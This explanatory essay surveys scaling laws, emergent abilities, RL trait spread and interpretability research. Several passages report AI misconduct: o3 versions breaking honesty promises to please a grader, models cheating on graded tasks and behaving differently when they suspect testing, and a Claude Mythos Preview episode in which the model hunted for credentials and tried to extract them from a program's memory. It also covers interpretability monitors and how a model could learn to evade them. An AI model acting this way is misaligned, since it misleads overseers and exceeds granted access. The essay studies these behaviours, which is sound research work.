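Engineers can make some predictions without a theory of data. They train several small models, plot the results and extend the line to a larger one. This method predicts the loss very well, which counts against Hopfield's claim that nobody knows the limits of the technology. But a developer who can predict a model's loss still doesn't know whether the model will be able to break into a bank's computers, or whether it will lie about what it has done.

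### Scaling laws

In a power law, multiplying one quantity by ten always multiplies another by the same factor, whatever the starting point. For language models, the law connecting loss and computation is roughly

L = A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is the number of arithmetic operations in training, A is a constant and α is the exponent. If α is 0.05, ten times the computation multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which is a drop of about 11%.

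| Increase in computation | Remaining loss |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 89% |
| 100 times | 79% |
| 10,000 times | 63% |
| 1 million times | 50% |

An 11% reduction in loss greatly increases the probability that a model gives to a long passage. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. That probability is typically 13.5% at a loss of 2 and 16.8% at a loss of 1.78. Over 100 tokens these gains multiply, so the model gives the whole passage a probability nearly three billion times as high as before.

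Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) published these laws in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, with an exponent of about 0.05 for computation. They advised developers to spend most of any extra computation on more parameters. Two years later, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) found that data should grow as fast as parameters. Their formula was

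L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is a floor that no model can get below, because people's choice of words is partly unpredictable. The team compared two models that cost about the same to train. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, and the formula gives it a loss of 1.99. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data, for a loss of 1.94. Chinchilla also did better on most other tests.

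Both teams fitted their curves to careful experiments but gave developers different advice. A scaling law describes one way of training, and its curve can shift when engineers change the method. Engineers therefore need a good learning rate at every model size, which μP helps them find.

Forecasts are impressive when the method is fixed. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of the computation. Outsiders can rarely check such forecasts. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that when OpenAI published its loss measurements in November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that they would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position.

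### Where the exponents come from

Simon and colleagues compare scaling laws to Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which described the orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them. Without an explanation for scaling laws, engineers can't tell in advance where one will stop working, and they have to measure its exponent again whenever they substantially change the data or the architecture.

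Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) took a step towards an explanation in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They derived the exponent for data when a model has enough parameters and computation that only more text would improve it.

Their theory uses two properties of the text. The first is that the next token becomes less uncertain as more text precedes it. Almost anything can follow "the", but much less can follow "Maria put the soup on the". The uncertainty falls roughly as *n*^(−γ), where *n* is the number of preceding tokens. The second is that the statistical link between two tokens weakens as they get farther apart, roughly as *n*^(−β), where *n* is now the distance between them.

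A weak link is hard to notice in a small sample, just as it takes many tosses to notice a slightly unfair coin. In a text of P tokens, chance alone produces apparent links with a strength of about 1/√P, so a model can't detect real links weaker than that. Setting *n*^(−β) equal to 1/√P gives the longest distance over which the model can learn anything:

*n** = P^(1/2β)

More data therefore lets the model use more context. If the model quickly learns to use all the context within reach, the part of the loss above the floor falls as

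(*n**)^(−γ) = P^(−γ/2β)

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories generated by language models, Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, so the predicted exponent, γ/(2β), is 0.185. Ten times as many stories should let a model use 3.7 times as much preceding text and remove 35% of the loss above the floor. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141, so the same increase in data should remove 28%. Transformers trained on the two collections improved at about these rates.

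The match is good evidence because the theory has no adjustable constants to fit to the loss curves. But it is not quite a prediction from the text alone, because there are far too many possible contexts to count, and Cagnetta and colleagues instead estimated γ from models they had already trained. Their models could use only a few tens of tokens of context, whereas current commercial models can take in more than 100,000.

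The architecture also matters. Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks to improve more slowly than the formula predicts, and in a simple artificial language a different type of deep network improved faster. They also cite Barkeshli and others, who found power laws in models trained on random walks, data with no obvious power law in them. Similar curves may well have different causes. Nobody can yet calculate the exponent for computation for a new architecture and a new mixture of data.

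### Do abilities appear suddenly?

A model's abilities can change suddenly with size even when loss falls smoothly. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. On tasks such as adding three-digit numbers, small and somewhat larger models got almost nothing right, but scores rose steeply beyond a certain size. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small models' results. This is very close to Hopfield's claim that people can't guess a large system's properties from its parts.

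Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring often creates the jump. Suppose the correct answer to a problem has ten tokens and the model gets a point only if all ten are right. If each token is right with the same probability, independently of the others, the results are:

| Probability that each token is right | Probability that the whole answer is right |
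|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The model improves a great deal between 50% and 70%, but its score barely rises on a test that gives no partial credit. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored arithmetic answers by how many characters were wrong, the improvement was much smoother. In one large collection of tests, over 92% of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

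This explains many of the jumps, but the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters to users, since a computer program with one wrong character may not run at all. Partial credit can give early warning of a jump, but only if someone has already thought of the ability and written a test for it, and Hopfield was worried about properties that nobody had thought of.

Forecasts can fail even for a known task. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with a thousandth of the computation. But on a test of judging whether a bet was wise, regardless of its outcome, earlier models had done worse as they grew, and GPT-4 reversed the trend and did very well.

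### Equal loss, unequal scores

A combined score for many tests is usually steadier than the score for one, but loss has predicted it less well since 2024. Developers now train language models in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, and scaling laws describe how its loss falls. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, and a grader, usually a program or another model, scores the attempts. Training then makes highly scored attempts more likely. Pretraining loss does not depend on this second stage, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

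Kaplan, the lead author of the 2020 paper, is now chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic. He compared OpenAI's published losses with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark results. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives his figures:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
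| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

Pachocki proposed that companies use loss to set limits on new models. One of Kaplan's objections is that loss does not reliably predict scores. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores well below o1 and o3, which OpenAI trained with far more reinforcement learning. Three Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

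Training computation doesn't reliably predict scores either. IT之家 reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That is less than a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4, a 2025 model, but the best of the newer models are much more capable.

The second stage, reinforcement learning, also has some regularities. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) describes experiments with eight models and seven training algorithms. Most of the gain in reasoning came from changes to the weights along a single direction, and these changes grew almost linearly. Extrapolating from an early part of the run sped up training by up to 2.5 times and kept over 96% of the reasoning performance. Engineers can therefore forecast the end of such a run once it has started, but only for the kinds of performance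 they measure.

### Why unrewarded traits spread

A model's dispositions are what it tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether to admit a mistake or hide it. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) announced that the organisation, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, would prioritise studying how such behaviour arises in future models. It explained that no one can tell from tests of today's models what the next generation will do.

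In a harmless example of this difficulty, ChatGPT began to mention goblins more often in late 2025. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s ‘goblin’ problem*, the word's frequency had risen by 175% when OpenAI looked into it, and later models used it even more. While training a "Nerdy" personality, the company had unknowingly given especially high rewards to metaphors with creatures in them. OpenAI found this cause only after people had noticed the effect.

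Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this kind of spread with an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation:

ΔT = Cov(ω, *s*)

T is the share of the model's responses that have a trait, and ΔT is the change in that share after one training step. For each response, *s* is 1 if it has the trait and 0 if it does not, and ω is the factor by which the step changes the response's probability. Cov, the covariance, measures how much ω and *s* rise together. Suppose 10% of responses mention goblins and a training step makes those responses 1.2 times as likely. The covariance is 0.1 × 1.2 − 0.1 = 0.02, so ΔT is 0.02 and the share rises to 12%. This can happen even if the grader ignores goblins, as long as responses that mention them tend to score well for some other reason. A trait cannot spread this way if no response already has it.

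Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question included a hint presented as coming from another person, and the model earned a reward only for the correct answer. When the hints were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. The equation closely matched how this tendency grew.

That match is unsurprising for traits that can be read off a response, because for those traits the equation follows from the definitions and must hold apart from sampling error. The equation also requires ω, which researchers can calculate only after the training step. It is useful for finding out what is spreading during a run, but it doesn't predict which traits a future model will have.

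*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It is meant to measure the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the team tested it on several kinds of reinforcement learning. It leads to the prediction that, for the same amount of computation, training on more varied tasks favours strategies that work on all of them, such as working out what the grader rewards and doing that.

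Variety in training tasks could matter, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each round of training on a task multiplies the odds of every successful approach by 1.01. After 1,000 rounds on one kind of task, a trick that works only on that task and a habit of guessing what the grader wants have both gained a factor of about 21,000, so whichever was rarer is still rarer. If the 1,000 rounds are instead divided equally among ten kinds of task, each with its own trick, each trick gets only 100 rounds and gains a factor of 2.7. Guessing what the grader wants works on all ten, so it still gains a factor of 21,000. Even if it started out 1,000 times rarer than each trick, it ends up nearly eight times as common.

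*Physics of RL* reports a similar result in a toy model. The rarer the habit is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before the habit takes over, and the relation is close to a power law. To apply this relation to a real model, a developer would need to know how common the habit was before training and how to measure the variety of the tasks.

### A test on versions of o3

Pleasing the grader is hard to detect because the grader usually rewards what the developers want, so a model that optimizes for the grader's approval usually behaves the same as one that optimizes for the task. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models had learned about the grader.

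Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 that the company had saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in the other's, these preferences are reversed. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

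The researchers could have put the grader's preference in the prompt instead, but a capable model might not have treated it as true, or might have detected a test and given the answer that looked best.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

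Each percentage comes from about 300 attempts. The late version had broken the promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the documents mainly made it honest when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty.

Later versions may simply absorb any invented document more thoroughly. Højmark and colleagues checked this with 14 programming tests in which the conflict was mostly about style, such as which quotation marks to use. On average, later versions sided more with the grader. When the documents set two authorities other than the grader against each other, the results changed little during training. This makes the simpler explanation less likely, though the shift toward the grader was stronger on some tests than on others.

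Extra training in cheating had a similar effect. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on programming tests shifted toward the grader's preference by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

These results do not establish a general law. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a course project, so it is weaker evidence than the original. The two models also differ in many ways, and nobody yet knows which difference would explain the conflicting results.

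### How far a trait spreads

It is just as hard to predict where else a trait will show up. In 2025, researchers who trained a model to write insecure code found that it also gave harmful advice on unrelated subjects. By contrast, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst reinforcement learning tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. According to *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, this model cheated readily on graded tasks but otherwise behaved no worse than the regular one. It helped with harmful requests only when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible to it.

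Good traits can spread too. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that a model improved on 44 of 53 tests after OpenAI added a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness and concern for people's well-being. Training on health conversations alone also reduced cheating on other tasks. Developers can use this method without knowing why it works, but they have to run the tests to find out which traits have spread.

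Misaligned behaviour seems to decrease as models get larger. In Anthropic's automated tests, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19 for misaligned behaviour, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and the larger Fable 5.2 scored 2.67, IT之家 reports. A reliable law of this kind would be excellent news about scaling, but Kaplan warns that models' growing awareness of being tested complicates the result.

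Hopfield's worry therefore applies much less to a larger model's loss than to its dispositions. Ranked from most to least predictable:

| What developers want to know | What they can do before training | Why the forecast may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Extend a curve from small models | A new architecture, dataset or training method can change the curve |
| Overall test scores | Compare models that had similar training | Reinforcement learning can raise scores while the loss stays the same |
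| A particular ability | Look for gradual progress in small models, using partial credit | The trend can reverse, and nobody tests for an ability they haven't thought of |
| Dispositions | Guess which traits the training will favour | A trait can spread in one model and not in another, and a model may behave differently when it notices a test |

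## Reading the mechanisms inside trained networks

If developers can't forecast a model's dispositions, they could still look for them inside the finished network. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a well-known case for this in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. He compares testing a model for deceit to asking people whether they are terrorists. You may learn something from how they answer, but you can't rely on it.

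### Amodei's race

Amodei traces several problems to ignorance of how models work internally. Developers can't rule out harmful behaviour they can't predict. People who disagreed about whether to fear deceptive AI couldn't settle the argument, because nobody had caught a model having deceitful thoughts in real use. Companies discover jailbreaks, the tricks that get past a model's safeguards, only by trying them out. Lenders can't use these models for mortgage decisions where the law requires an explanation.

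Amodei wants a checkup like an MRI scan that would find tendencies to lie or seek power, so that developers could treat the model and scan it again. He would bet strongly that researchers will get there within five to ten years, but he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027, well before the date Amodei would bet on. His argument about pace is the same as Wiener's, with specific dates added. Amodei did not ask companies to stop, because he believes people can steer AI's progress but not halt it.

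He also described an exercise at Anthropic in which a "red team" deliberately gave a model a flaw and four "blue teams" tried to find it. Three succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. The fourth team could only chat with the model, while the others also had its weights and training data, so the exercise doesn't show how much the tools contributed. Every team also knew there was a flaw to find.

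Researchers use the tools to look for features, which are patterns of internal activity, and circuits, which are groups of connected features that together carry out a step of computation. Both ideas come from work on image networks, which *Zoom In* summarized in 2020. Its examples include a neuron that detects cars by combining the outputs of neurons that detect parts such as wheels, which have to be below the body of the car.

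### A network that researchers took apart completely

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explained nearly everything that one small network does. The network did modular addition, which is like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. The task used 113 hours instead of 12, numbered from 0 to 112, so 100 + 50 is 37.

The researchers trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons to add pairs of numbers. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 pairs and tested it on the rest. The network received the numbers as unrelated symbols, with no information about their order or size.

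The network soon got every training example right but did badly on the test pairs, as expected if it had memorized the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its test accuracy rose steeply to almost 100%. Other researchers had discovered this kind of delayed generalization in 2022 and named it grokking.

Inside the network, Nanda and colleagues found an algorithm based on angles:

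1. Turn each number into an angle. The number *a* becomes 360° × *k* × *a*/113, where *k* is a fixed whole number called the frequency. The network stores the angle as a sine and a cosine.
2. Add the two angles, using the school formula cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* and the matching one for the sine.
3. Give each possible answer a score, which is the cosine of the difference between its own angle and the sum. The score is 1 if the angles are equal and lower if they are not.

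With a frequency of 14, the number 100 becomes an angle of about 140° and 50 becomes 70°, leaving out full turns. The sum is 210°, which is also the angle for 37. The wrap-around at 113 needs no extra step, because a full turn brings an angle back to where it started.

One frequency isn't enough, because some wrong answers have almost the same angle as the right one. The angle for 45 is only 3° from the angle for 37, so 45 scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, 37 gets a total of 5 and 45 gets 1.4.

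The researchers had good evidence for this account. The formula explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When they removed the five frequencies, the network did no better than chance, and when they removed all the others, it did slightly better than before. The explanation is short, anyone can calculate with it, and a programmer could use it to set the weights by hand. It therefore meets the test Lillicrap and Kording set for Go, though adding on a clock is much easier than playing Go.

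Even for this task, no single explanation covers every network. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) recounts that other researchers named the algorithm above the "clock" and found networks that use a different one, which they called the "pizza". Some networks use several algorithms in parallel.

### Why the network improved so late

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the mechanism, they could track it as it formed. They measured the loss with only the five frequencies in place, to see how well the new mechanism worked alone, and the loss without those frequencies, to see how much the network still depended on memorized answers. Both measures changed steadily long before test accuracy jumped.

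Training had three phases. The network first memorized its examples, then built the mechanism while keeping the memorized answers. Finally, weight decay removed those answers. Accuracy jumped in this third phase, after the mechanism was in place. Without regularization such as weight decay, the network did not grok.

This is encouraging for anyone who fears sudden new abilities, because this one developed gradually and looked sudden only in the test score. But the researchers chose their measures after studying the finished network. They could not have known which five frequencies to watch during that first run, so researchers can use the method as a warning only for a mechanism that someone has already found in an earlier network.

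*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) offers a reason for the switch. A network needs larger weights to memorize more examples, but the general mechanism doesn't. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so with enough examples, training favors the general mechanism. The explanation also predicts that a network that has grokked should go back to memorizing if training continues on a much smaller set of examples, and experiments confirmed this.

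### More features than neurons

The neurons of a language model are harder to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a single neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, which means "having several meanings".

The usual explanation is superposition. A network can represent a feature as a pattern across many neurons, and if the patterns overlap, it can represent more features than it has neurons. These patterns often combine by simple addition. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) gives the example of an image network in which the activity for an elephant plus the activity for a pink ball is close to the activity for a picture of both. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against confusing superposition with polysemanticity, since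 superposition is only one possible cause of the polysemantic neurons that researchers observe.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied the cause in very small networks, which had to compress several features into fewer numbers and then recover them. When each feature was usually absent, a network could fit five features into two numbers. It represented them as five arrows of length 1, pointing to the corners of a pentagon. To store a set of features, the network adds their arrows, and to read a feature, it measures how far the result extends along that feature's arrow:

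| Features present | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

If the network ignores any reading up to 0.31, it handles the first case correctly, but in the second it detects only feature 2, which isn't there. This error is much like the mixtures in a Hopfield network, which also come from storing many patterns in the same place. Superposition is therefore useful only if the features rarely occur together.

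### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to undo superposition. Its input is the activity in one layer of the model, and its output is a much longer list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. It then has to rebuild the original activity from that list. Training minimizes

|*x* − *x*′|² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + *f*₃ + …)

where *x* is the activity, *x*′ is the rebuilt version and each *f* is the strength of one feature. The setting λ puts a price on using features. If λ is 0.5, a feature with a strength of 2 costs 1, so using it is worthwhile only if it reduces the squared error by more than 1. People or other AI models then read the passages that activate each feature most strongly and give it a name.

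Bricken and colleagues tried this on a one-layer model with 512 neurons. In 2024, Anthropic scaled it up to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) reports that the features included cities, people and chemical elements, with related ones close together. Features for Alcatraz and the 1906 earthquake, for example, were near the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers amplified the bridge feature, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This is better evidence of the feature's role than its name is, because it shows that the feature affects what the model writes.

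Amodei says researchers found over 30 million features in this model, but he believes even a small model may have a billion or more concepts. If he is right, those features cover at most about 3% of the model's concepts. The researchers had no estimate of the total, and Axios notes that finding every feature might take more computing power than was used to train the model. To measure how much its own features missed, OpenAI replaced some of GPT-4's internal activity with a version rebuilt from 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

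It is also unclear how many of these features reflect what the model has learned. Researchers have trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing, and found that the features score about as well on some common measures as those from trained transformers.

### Attribution graphs

A list of features doesn't show how the model gets from one to the next. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published attribution graphs, which trace these steps for a single prompt. Each graph is a diagram of the active features, with arrows showing how strongly each one contributes to other features and to the next token.

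To draw the diagram, the researchers first train a replacement for part of the model. The replacement is made of features, each of which takes the activity at one layer as input and contributes to the layers after it. The arrows can then be simple multiplications, which a computer can follow backwards from the answer to the prompt. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* repeated the method on GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model from 2019, and needed 589,824 features.

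When Claude was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, its features for Texas and "capital" together led to the answer Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the answer became Sacramento. The model evidently identified the state as an intermediate step rather than just using a memorized link between Dallas and Austin.

Other graphs were more surprising. Emmanuel Ameisen of Anthropic says in O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World* that models often settle on words several tokens ahead, though they produce one token at a time. When writing poetry, Claude can choose a rhyme before it writes the line leading up to it. To add 36 and 59, it used one path to estimate the total and another to work out the last digit. When asked how it had done this, it described the school method of carrying the one. A model's account of its reasoning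 is therefore not a reliable substitute for examining its internal mechanisms.

Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The replacement matched the original model's next token only about half of the time, so the graphs include terms for the activity it fails to reproduce. The graphs also take attention as given. In the sentence about Maria's soup, a graph could show what the model does with the information from "soup", but not why "it" gets a high score with "soup" and a low one with "stove".

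### Disappointing results and two responses

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, reported that sparse autoencoders had done worse than a much simpler tool, the linear probe, at detecting harmful requests. To build a probe, researchers record the model's activity on examples with and without harmful intent, then find the direction that best separates the two groups. The probe detected harmful requests almost perfectly, including kinds missing from its examples. Detectors built from autoencoder features did noticeably worse on those unfamiliar kinds. The team then reduced its work on autoencoders.

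*Methodological disaster zone* reports that autoencoders also performed worse than simple methods on AxBench, a set of tests for detecting and steering concepts in models. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams produced conflicting maps of the same model, and that features were often vaguer than their names suggested. A feature named "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to passages with no obvious connection to religion.

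A probe can only find what its labeled examples show, so these comparisons mostly concern known problems. An autoencoder lists features without labeled examples, which could help find the hidden properties that worried Hopfield. But this advantage is hard to measure, and someone still has to notice the important feature among millions.

Researchers drew different conclusions. Nanda's team moved towards what it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team starts from a safety problem, tries the simplest method first and accepts partial answers if they help. Leo Gao of OpenAI still wants to explain networks completely and does not think the earlier failures show that this is impossible. OpenAI has trained models in which most of the weights are zero, so that each neuron has few connections and the model's circuits are simpler to follow.

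Some people doubt that anyone will explain a large network completely. In October 2024, Yoshua Bengio said that for fundamental reasons he didn't expect researchers ever to interpret what happens inside neural networks, according to Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad*. He hoped instead to split the process that leads to an AI's answers into parts people can interpret. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Chris Olah of Anthropic, who founded much of the field, as suggesting that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

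### Cammarata's second look at neurons

On October 15, 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire published an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He thinks researchers gave up on single neurons too early. Cammarata helped create the view he now disputes. He co-wrote *Zoom In* and later worked on OpenAI's attempt to explain every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model.

In that attempt, described in OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each of the 307,200 neurons, then used it to predict when the neuron would be active. The score measured how well the predictions matched the neuron's actual activity, and most explanations scored poorly. According to the Hindustan Times, Cammarata had interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons, but he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500.

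Cammarata's best example is a neuron in an old image network that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. For years, researchers took it as proof that networks pack unrelated things together, but Cammarata concluded that it detects pointed, V-like shapes. It also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These further cases matter because people can find something in common between almost any two pictures, so a good explanation also has to predict which new pictures will activate the neuron.

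Mowshowitz quotes the essay at length in *I Can See Everything*. Cammarata believes that most of the remaining mixtures come from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and adds related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responded to "pr", encoded web addresses and some Bengali. The mixture looked arbitrary until he decoded the addresses and found words containing "pr".

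In a preliminary study of Qwen3-32B, a newer and much larger model, he treats the positive and negative directions of a neuron's activity as separate "neuron poles" and estimates that about 90% of these poles have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He reports similar results for models as large as Kimi K3. If this is right, larger models are easier to read in one respect, because their neurons have narrower meanings. He also expects the work to get easier as it goes on, as in a crossword, where each answer limits what the others can be.

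*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a circuit made of ordinary neurons can be about as small as one made of autoencoder features. Researchers may therefore be able to trace a computation without first training an autoencoder.

The jump from 1.7% to 70% is less dramatic than it sounds because Cammarata changed both the tools and the standard. In 2023, an explanation had to predict the neuron's activity well, whereas now the neuron has to have one main meaning, which is a looser requirement. The sample is large enough that chance would shift the result by only about four percentage points either way. Mowshowitz warns that the early figure isn't directly comparable with the 90% for newer models. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* notes that a technical paper was still to come.

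Nanda called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely. According to the Hindustan Times, he also doubts that reading neurons separately can ever guarantee a complete picture. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active at the same time as a neuron for socks.

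The joke makes the same point as Hopfield's argument about collective properties. GPT-2 XL alone has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and most circuits have more than two neurons. A high percentage of understood neurons can also mislead. If a behaviour depends on 20 neurons and researchers understand 90% of all neurons, with the gaps falling at random, there is only a 12% chance that they understand all 20. A label also usually describes what activates a neuron, not how the neuron affects the rest of the network.

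Cammarata's crossword analogy is a fair reply to some of this, since researchers can catch a wrong label on one neuron by checking its neighbours. But Nanda is right about guarantees. To show that a model has no dangerous plan, researchers would have to check the combinations, and nobody has described a way to do that for a large model.

### Interpretability in safety assessments

Developers already use partial readings of a network's mechanisms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company gave only to selected partners, describes the company's first large-scale use of interpretability tools to monitor training. Staff trained an autoencoder on one layer and chose features related to concerns such as deception, unsafe behaviour and cheating on tasks. They regularly sampled transcripts from training and flagged those in which one of these features was unusually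 active. Another Claude model sorted the flagged transcripts and discarded harmless ones, such as fiction about deceit, and people read the most worrying.

In one flagged transcript, the task involved deleting files, but because of a bug the model had no tool to delete them. It emptied the files instead, which was a valid solution and would probably have looked fine to anyone who checked only the result. While the model considered emptying them, a feature for guilt and shame over wrongdoing became active. Anthropic worried that rewarding such an episode could teach the model to ignore restrictions that it represents as morally important.

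In another case, the model lacked the credentials to submit some code. When the user replied "But you did it before!", it searched the computer for credentials and finally tried to extract them from a running program's memory. Features for security risks and data leaks were active while it did this. Anthropic concluded that the model represented the actions as unsafe, but found no clear evidence that it represented them as wrong. In June, Anthropic reported that a later model, Mythos 5, showed internal signs of recognizing reckless actions as transgressions while it carried them out.

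The monitoring led Anthropic to fix some problems with training. Anthropic did not use the features themselves as a training signal, probably because a model penalized for activating a deception feature might learn to deceive without activating it, which would make the monitor useless. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview mainly because tests had shown that the model could find and exploit flaws in software.

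Anthropic's experiments suggest that switching off the parts of a model that produce cheating or deceit will be harder than some people hope. Amplifying features related to forbidden actions sometimes made destructive behaviour more likely. At other times it made such behaviour less likely, apparently because the model treated the action as a violation and held back. Activity patterns for positive emotions made destructive actions more likely, and those for negative emotions made them less likely. Turning down every feature with an unpleasant name might well make the model more dangerous.

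Anthropic acknowledges that the tools also have limits. One tool, which translates internal activity into sentences, sometimes invents details. Most of the analyses used early versions of the model, which may have behaved differently from the final one. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the findings, adds that internal readings suggested the model suspected it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, which makes good behaviour in those tests harder to interpret.

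Anthropic began with a list of concerns and added features that staff happened to notice. This works for deception, which everyone expects, but a harmful property that nobody has imagined would not be on the list. Anthropic's goal for 2027 is for interpretability to detect *most* problems, and it is hard to say whether the company is close without knowing how many problems there are. Planting flaws, as the red team did, gives a rough estimate, but only for the kinds of flaw people think of planting.

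### What theory could add, and what it could gain

Anthropic traced some of the destructive behaviour to training data that had directly rewarded it, but had difficulty explaining the other changes that came with later training by any general internal mechanism. A theory of how mechanisms form might help, and so might a better definition of "feature". Researchers currently use the word for a single neuron, a direction found by an autoencoder or a direction found by a probe, and these often don't match.

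Modular multiplication shows how much the definition can matter. Researchers who looked for frequencies in networks trained on it found that nearly all of them were present, and concluded that multiplication used a different and less readable algorithm than addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they had used the wrong mathematics. On a clock with seven hours, the powers of 3 produce every number except zero:

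| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

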